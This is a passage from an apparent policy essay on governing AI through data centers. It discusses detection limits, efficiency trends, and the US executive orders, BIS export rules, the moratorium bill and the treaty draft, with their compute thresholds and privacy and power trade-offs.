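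Baker and colleagues largely agree with Scher and Thiergart about the search for hidden sites. But much of the equipment for checking what chips are doing would be installed in data centers, so a regulator would still need access to them. Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, though they think focusing on data centers may be enough within one country, where companies are less able to hide a site than a foreign state is.

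Most of this system doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues say that the technical layers need substantial research before states could rely on them, while whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation. Whistleblower programs and interviews depend on many people knowing about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but projects may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

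### Whether smaller sites will come to matter

Satellite detection seems to work best for data centers above 10 MW, and frontier sites are now about a hundred times that size. This margin is useful only while dangerous capabilities require large sites.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this requirement changes. They write a model's performance as *p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*, where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *fₕ* converts money into computing operations and *fₐ* converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *fₕ* and better algorithms improve *fₐ*, so it costs less to reach a fixed level of performance. They call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

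For language models, Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that trend and the 34 percent yearly rise in performance per watt continued, a capability that needs a 100 MW site today would need only a 10 MW site after about 20 months. A rule meant to control that capability would by then have to cover sites that satellites can barely detect.

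Leading developers benefit from the same improvements, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, and one that spends more gets further ahead. The most advanced capabilities should therefore still appear first at the largest sites, unless performance reaches a ceiling or a developer publishes its model for anyone to use. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments could use that time to study new capabilities and prepare defenses before others acquire those capabilities. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that any system could permanently prevent the use of a fixed amount of compute.

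So far, efficiency gains have not made large sites unnecessary. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that frontier development still required thousands of specialized chips, despite efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1. Companies have since built much larger sites, which suggests that they still benefit from concentrating hardware, although some of that hardware serves customers.

Splitting training across several sites could make each site smaller without reducing the total computing power. Google and OpenAI have reportedly done this with large facilities. Scher and Thiergart consider a more extreme case, in which 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one site with 100,000. They think a state might accept a 30 percent higher cost to do this. When they wrote in 2024, most work on training over slow connections was still at a small scale, but in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten listed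 such methods among the trends that make detection harder.

Within one country, a regulator could add up all the chips a company controls. Baker and colleagues define a large cluster this way, as thousands of chips under a single owner or user, wherever the chips are. The regulator would then rely more on the company's records than on the size of its buildings, which wouldn't help find sites the company leaves out of those records.

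Inference is a bigger problem for a system built around large training runs. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies. Doing this on a large scale still takes a lot of hardware, and the methods that Baker and colleagues propose cover any use of thousands of chips over several months, but they mostly don't cover a small group running a powerful model on a few machines. Scher and Thiergart expect governance to be much harder if serious risks come from running existing models. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues tested would not help either, because it is designed to treat inference as permitted and not raise an alarm.

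## How governments and treaty drafters have used data centers as a lever

In 2023 the United States tried a mild form of data center governance based on reporting. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

### A duty to report large clusters

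The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) set a provisional definition of "large". The machines had to be in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so in physical terms the threshold is:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s

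100,000 × 10.2 kW ÷ 8 ≈ 128 MW

At 2023 prices, the servers alone would have cost about $4 billion. The order did not specify a numerical precision, and H100s work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a strict reading would halve these figures.

Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 110 to 225 data centers above 100 MW, the class that includes a 128 MW site. Few of those held mostly AI chips. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The premise that few sites matter was therefore right at this scale, and a regulator could have worked from a very short list.

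The list would be longer now. Colossus 2 has almost 15 times the computing power set as the threshold, and the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks average about 159 MW of power for computing equipment. The order told the department to update its criteria regularly, and those updates could have kept the list short by exempting clusters that would have been considered enormous in 2023.

Separately, developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, the security of the finished model and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster at the reporting threshold for clusters would need 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent.

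There is no documented link between *Compute at Scale* and the order. Biden signed the order six days before Pilz and Heim posted their survey, although the survey is dated July. The reporting rule the department proposed in September 2024 cites Epoch AI on the size of existing models, but it does not cite Pilz or Heim.

That proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have replaced a one-time mandatory survey of January 2024 with quarterly notices. Companies would have had to declare clusters and training runs planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The proposal also dropped the words "single datacenter", so a company could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings. But it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links. The rules would have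 applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

The order would also have required American cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model, and to make foreign resellers of their services do the same. The provisional test covered only runs above 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that also met the 10²⁰ threshold in one data center. A foreign customer could have stayed below the cluster threshold by renting 90,000 H100s and still finished a run of that size in about 32 days at 40 percent of full speed.

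In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry this out that would require identity checks on foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, traces the rules partly to a 2021 order on cyberattacks.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department never finalized the reporting rule. The cloud proposal also had a legal basis in the 2021 order, but AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

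A week before leaving office, Biden had signed another order that used federal land as the lever. According to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, developers that leased federal sites for frontier data centers would have had to evaluate their models and give the government access for national security purposes. The order came close to regulating models through data centers, but developers could avoid its conditions by building on private land. Trump revoked this order too, in July 2025.

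The European Union still has a reporting system for data centers, though it serves energy policy. Since 2024, the Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report figures such as energy use, water use and waste heat. That much power would run about 390 H100s, so the requirement covers much smaller sites than Biden's order did. An AI regulator could use the reports as a first list of sites to ask about, but they don't show which sites train AI models, because operators don't have to report what their customers compute.

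### Export rules that follow the customer

American export controls have gone further than reporting requirements. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have put AI chip exports worldwide under a licensing system. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. Close allies would have needed no license, most other countries could have expected approval, and China and similar countries could have expected refusal.

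The rule put trusted data center operators in a separate category. An approved American or allied company could get a single authorization to build data centers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS would then have had to vet the company instead of every shipment.

The rule never took practical effect. Industry, allied governments and members of Congress objected, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply fully, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. A later draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported its withdrawal in March 2026.

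BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left a large gap in export controls, because a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could rent the same chip in a third country.

BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already serving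 them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is:

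12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s, or about 1 MW

This limit is less than a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, and it applies to the computing power that covered customers receive, whatever the size of the building. A 100 MW data center that rents them a little over 1 percent of its capacity needs a license, and operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work between linked sites. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, a tenth of the amount that triggered the order's duty to report a model.

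Of the measures in force in December 2026, this one comes closest to regulating training through the data center. BIS names the training of advanced models as a target, makes operators investigate who owns their customers, and can cut off the operators' supply of chips. The operator has to act as both verifier and enforcer, in Heim and colleagues' terms.

But the deciding factor is where the customer is headquartered, which is much easier to check than what the customer is training. An American company can use the same chips to train any model it likes. The only part of the rule that depends on the workload is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts. To rely on it, an operator has to know that a customer is running a recommender system and not training a language model, which cloud providers usually cannot see.

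BIS loosened its limits on shipments in January 2026, when it began to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) required buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Together the two rules let BIS decide which Chinese companies can import or rent American computing power, but they do not block all access to it.

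### Stopping construction and restricting small clusters

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a blunter measure. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passed laws meeting several conditions. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, protect electricity customers and let affected communities reject a project.

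The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 MW that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack. Two Nvidia DGX H100 servers in one rack would reach that level. With the second test, an inspector could recognize an AI site from its equipment, without knowing what its customers do.

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would pause the growth of computing power in the United States, but existing data centers could keep training models of any size. Better algorithms could also keep raising capabilities on the same machines.

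Under the bill, the Energy Department could inspect sites and would have to publish quarterly reports on each one's water, energy, noise and jobs, but those reports would not have to cover chips or training runs. The bill would also ban exports of hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. In March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24, 2026.

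In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

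Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, draw about 20 kW and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could not easily break the ban. However, it could perform 10²² operations in 18 days, and detecting that under the treaty would require other evidence.

Converted into hardware and power, the thresholds differ by a factor of more than 6,000:

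| Measure | Threshold | H100s | Power for servers | Data centers at least this large, by Pilz and Heim's counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | 128 MW | At most 110 to 225 |
| Moratorium bill, equipment test | 20 MW | Up to 15,700 | Up to 20 MW | Some of the 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | 12 million units of processing performance | 750 | 1 MW | Between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW |
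| EU energy reporting | 500 kW | 390 | 0.5 MW | Between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW |
| Treaty draft | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02 MW | More than the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW |

Whether suitable sites are few therefore depends on where a law sets its threshold. The claim is true for Biden's order and roughly true for the moratorium bill, but not for the treaty, because an ordinary office could house 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expected investigators to be unable to trace about a million AI chips, which would be enough for about 62,500 clusters of that size.

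Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a coalition would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, intelligence work and inspections, then bring them together in monitored facilities. The treaty would create the chokepoint by law, so Scher and colleagues do not assume that the sites are already few. Until the chips were brought together, the search would depend on tracking them, and the small number of large data centers would help only with the chips already inside them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

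### Rules for companies and models

The other main American measures of 2026 apply to AI companies or finished models. A June order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before public release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Officials can use the 30 days to test a model, but by then its training is over and the location of the data center no longer matters much.

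The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, relies on audits of companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft are not on that list, although they own the chips at three of the five largest data centers that Epoch AI tracks.

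In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These duties would fall on the developer, but a government could use data centers to enforce them. Cluster reports or cloud records could help it notice a training run that a company had not declared.

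None of these measures limits training through the data center. The June order and the Accord are voluntary, so a developer that refused would face no penalty under either. That leaves a rule for Chinese customers and a bill against new buildings. The duty to report large clusters, which best fitted the theory of compute governance, ended in January 2025.

### Surveillance, power and foreign control

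Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that compute governance could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They proposed five safeguards:

1. Leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone.
2. Develop and use methods of monitoring that protect privacy.
3. Use controls on compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.
4. Review regularly which technologies are under control.
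5. Give every control substantive and procedural limits.

Biden's cluster reports did fairly well by these standards. They concerned a handful of large companies, included no customer data, and would have been confidential under the 2024 proposal. The identity checks for cloud customers did much worse. The order called for foreign resellers to verify every foreign account holder and keep records of payment details, internet addresses and the time of each login. The checks would have covered someone renting a small server for a website as well as a company training a frontier model. Limiting them to customers above a minimum amount of computing power would have met most of this objection, since almost no private individual rents thousands of AI chips.

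The treaty draft conflicts with the first safeguard more directly, because a university department or a small company could afford 16 chips. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips and might learn trade or military secrets. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that only much larger training runs cause it, has good reason to reject a threshold this low.

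Concentration of power is harder to solve with a threshold. A government that can cut off computing power can favor friendly companies or punish critics, and the treaty would give the leading role to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Its drafters concede that the treaty creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the current path creates more. Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so control of the hardware is concentrated even without regulation. That is an argument for some public authority over these companies, but not for one that courts or legislatures cannot check.

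The American record on procedure is weak. One president created the reporting duty by executive order, and the next abolished it the same way. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, and BIS is taking comments afterward.

Other governments have their own complaint about the November rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a license for hardware that Amazon can install in Malaysia without one. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

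The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) defends the rule as a way to stop customers from using remote computing to get around existing limits on shipments. This is a reasonable defense of the rule as it applies to Chinese customers, since a limit on imports has little effect if they can rent the same chips across the border. It is a weaker justification for the advantage for American operators. That advantage adds to the foreign control Richardson and colleagues described, because a country that wants AI data centers quickly now has another reason to let an American company run them.

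A building moratorium avoids most of the privacy problem because nobody has to inspect a customer's work to see that construction has stopped. But it can take the place of democratic oversight. Companies would still decide in private what to train on their existing hardware, and those with the most hardware would be protected from new competitors. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez do not offer their moratorium as a substitute for oversight, since its end depends on new laws, including federal review of AI products. But if Congress stopped construction and then failed to agree on those laws, the ban would stay in force indefinitely without giving the public any say over the models trained in existing data centers.
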